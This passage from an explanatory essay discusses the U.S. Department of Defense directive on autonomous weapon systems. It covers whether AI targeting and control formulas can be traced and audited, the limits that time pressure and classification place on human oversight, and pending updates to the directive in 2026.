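The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires AI in weapons to follow these principles. It covers semi-autonomous weapons and those that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also calls for realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain.

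The traceability principle does not require a particular type of model. An equation would make it easier to trace an output back to its inputs, but a network with thorough documentation and testing could also comply. The "relevant" staff may be engineers and testers, so a weapon could meet the principle even if the soldier using it had never seen the formula.

The rules are also changing. The directive dates from 2012, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as its latest update. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from the summer of 2026, describes the update as pending and criticises the lack of a settled meaning for "autonomous weapons".

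The definitions affect how much of a system has to be traceable. CSIS wants the department to treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A readable formula might cover only one step of that chain, so auditors would also have to examine the networks that find the targets and the software that passes information between the steps.

### Time pressure and secrecy

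The pendulum controller makes 20 decisions per second of simulated time. No one could check them one by one, so anyone reading a control formula must do so before the machine is in use.

Decisions about targets can be slower, but often only slightly. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, about as long as the fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study took to review one online order with a model's score. The Department of Defense directive does not require its usual review by senior officials for some weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, provided that a person supervises them. That person may have time to stop the weapon but probably not to work through a formula.

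No published experiment seems to have tested whether military operators catch more errors with an equation than with a network. The nearest evidence comes from doctors, judges and fraud analysts, who had more time and weren't under attack. Military operators might do better than those groups because they train intensively on particular equipment.

Secrecy limits outside critics even more than time limits operators. Armed forces have good reason to classify a targeting formula, because an enemy could read it too. If the formula relied heavily on a vehicle's length, the enemy could disguise it. Cyranka and colleagues similarly warn that an adversary who knew about a control formula's bad motions could push the machine into one of them, and might damage it. Networks are also vulnerable, since small changes to their inputs can cause unexpected outputs, but a short formula saves the attacker some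 work.

People without a security clearance can't inspect a classified equation any more than they can a classified network. Critics of the kidney equation could see its race multiplier in print and work out whom it affected. Outsiders couldn't do that with a secret weapon, and they would rarely have the records to compare its decisions with what was really there. The military's own engineers and testers are therefore best placed to benefit from a readable formula, because they have clearance and can study it for months before anyone uses the weapon.
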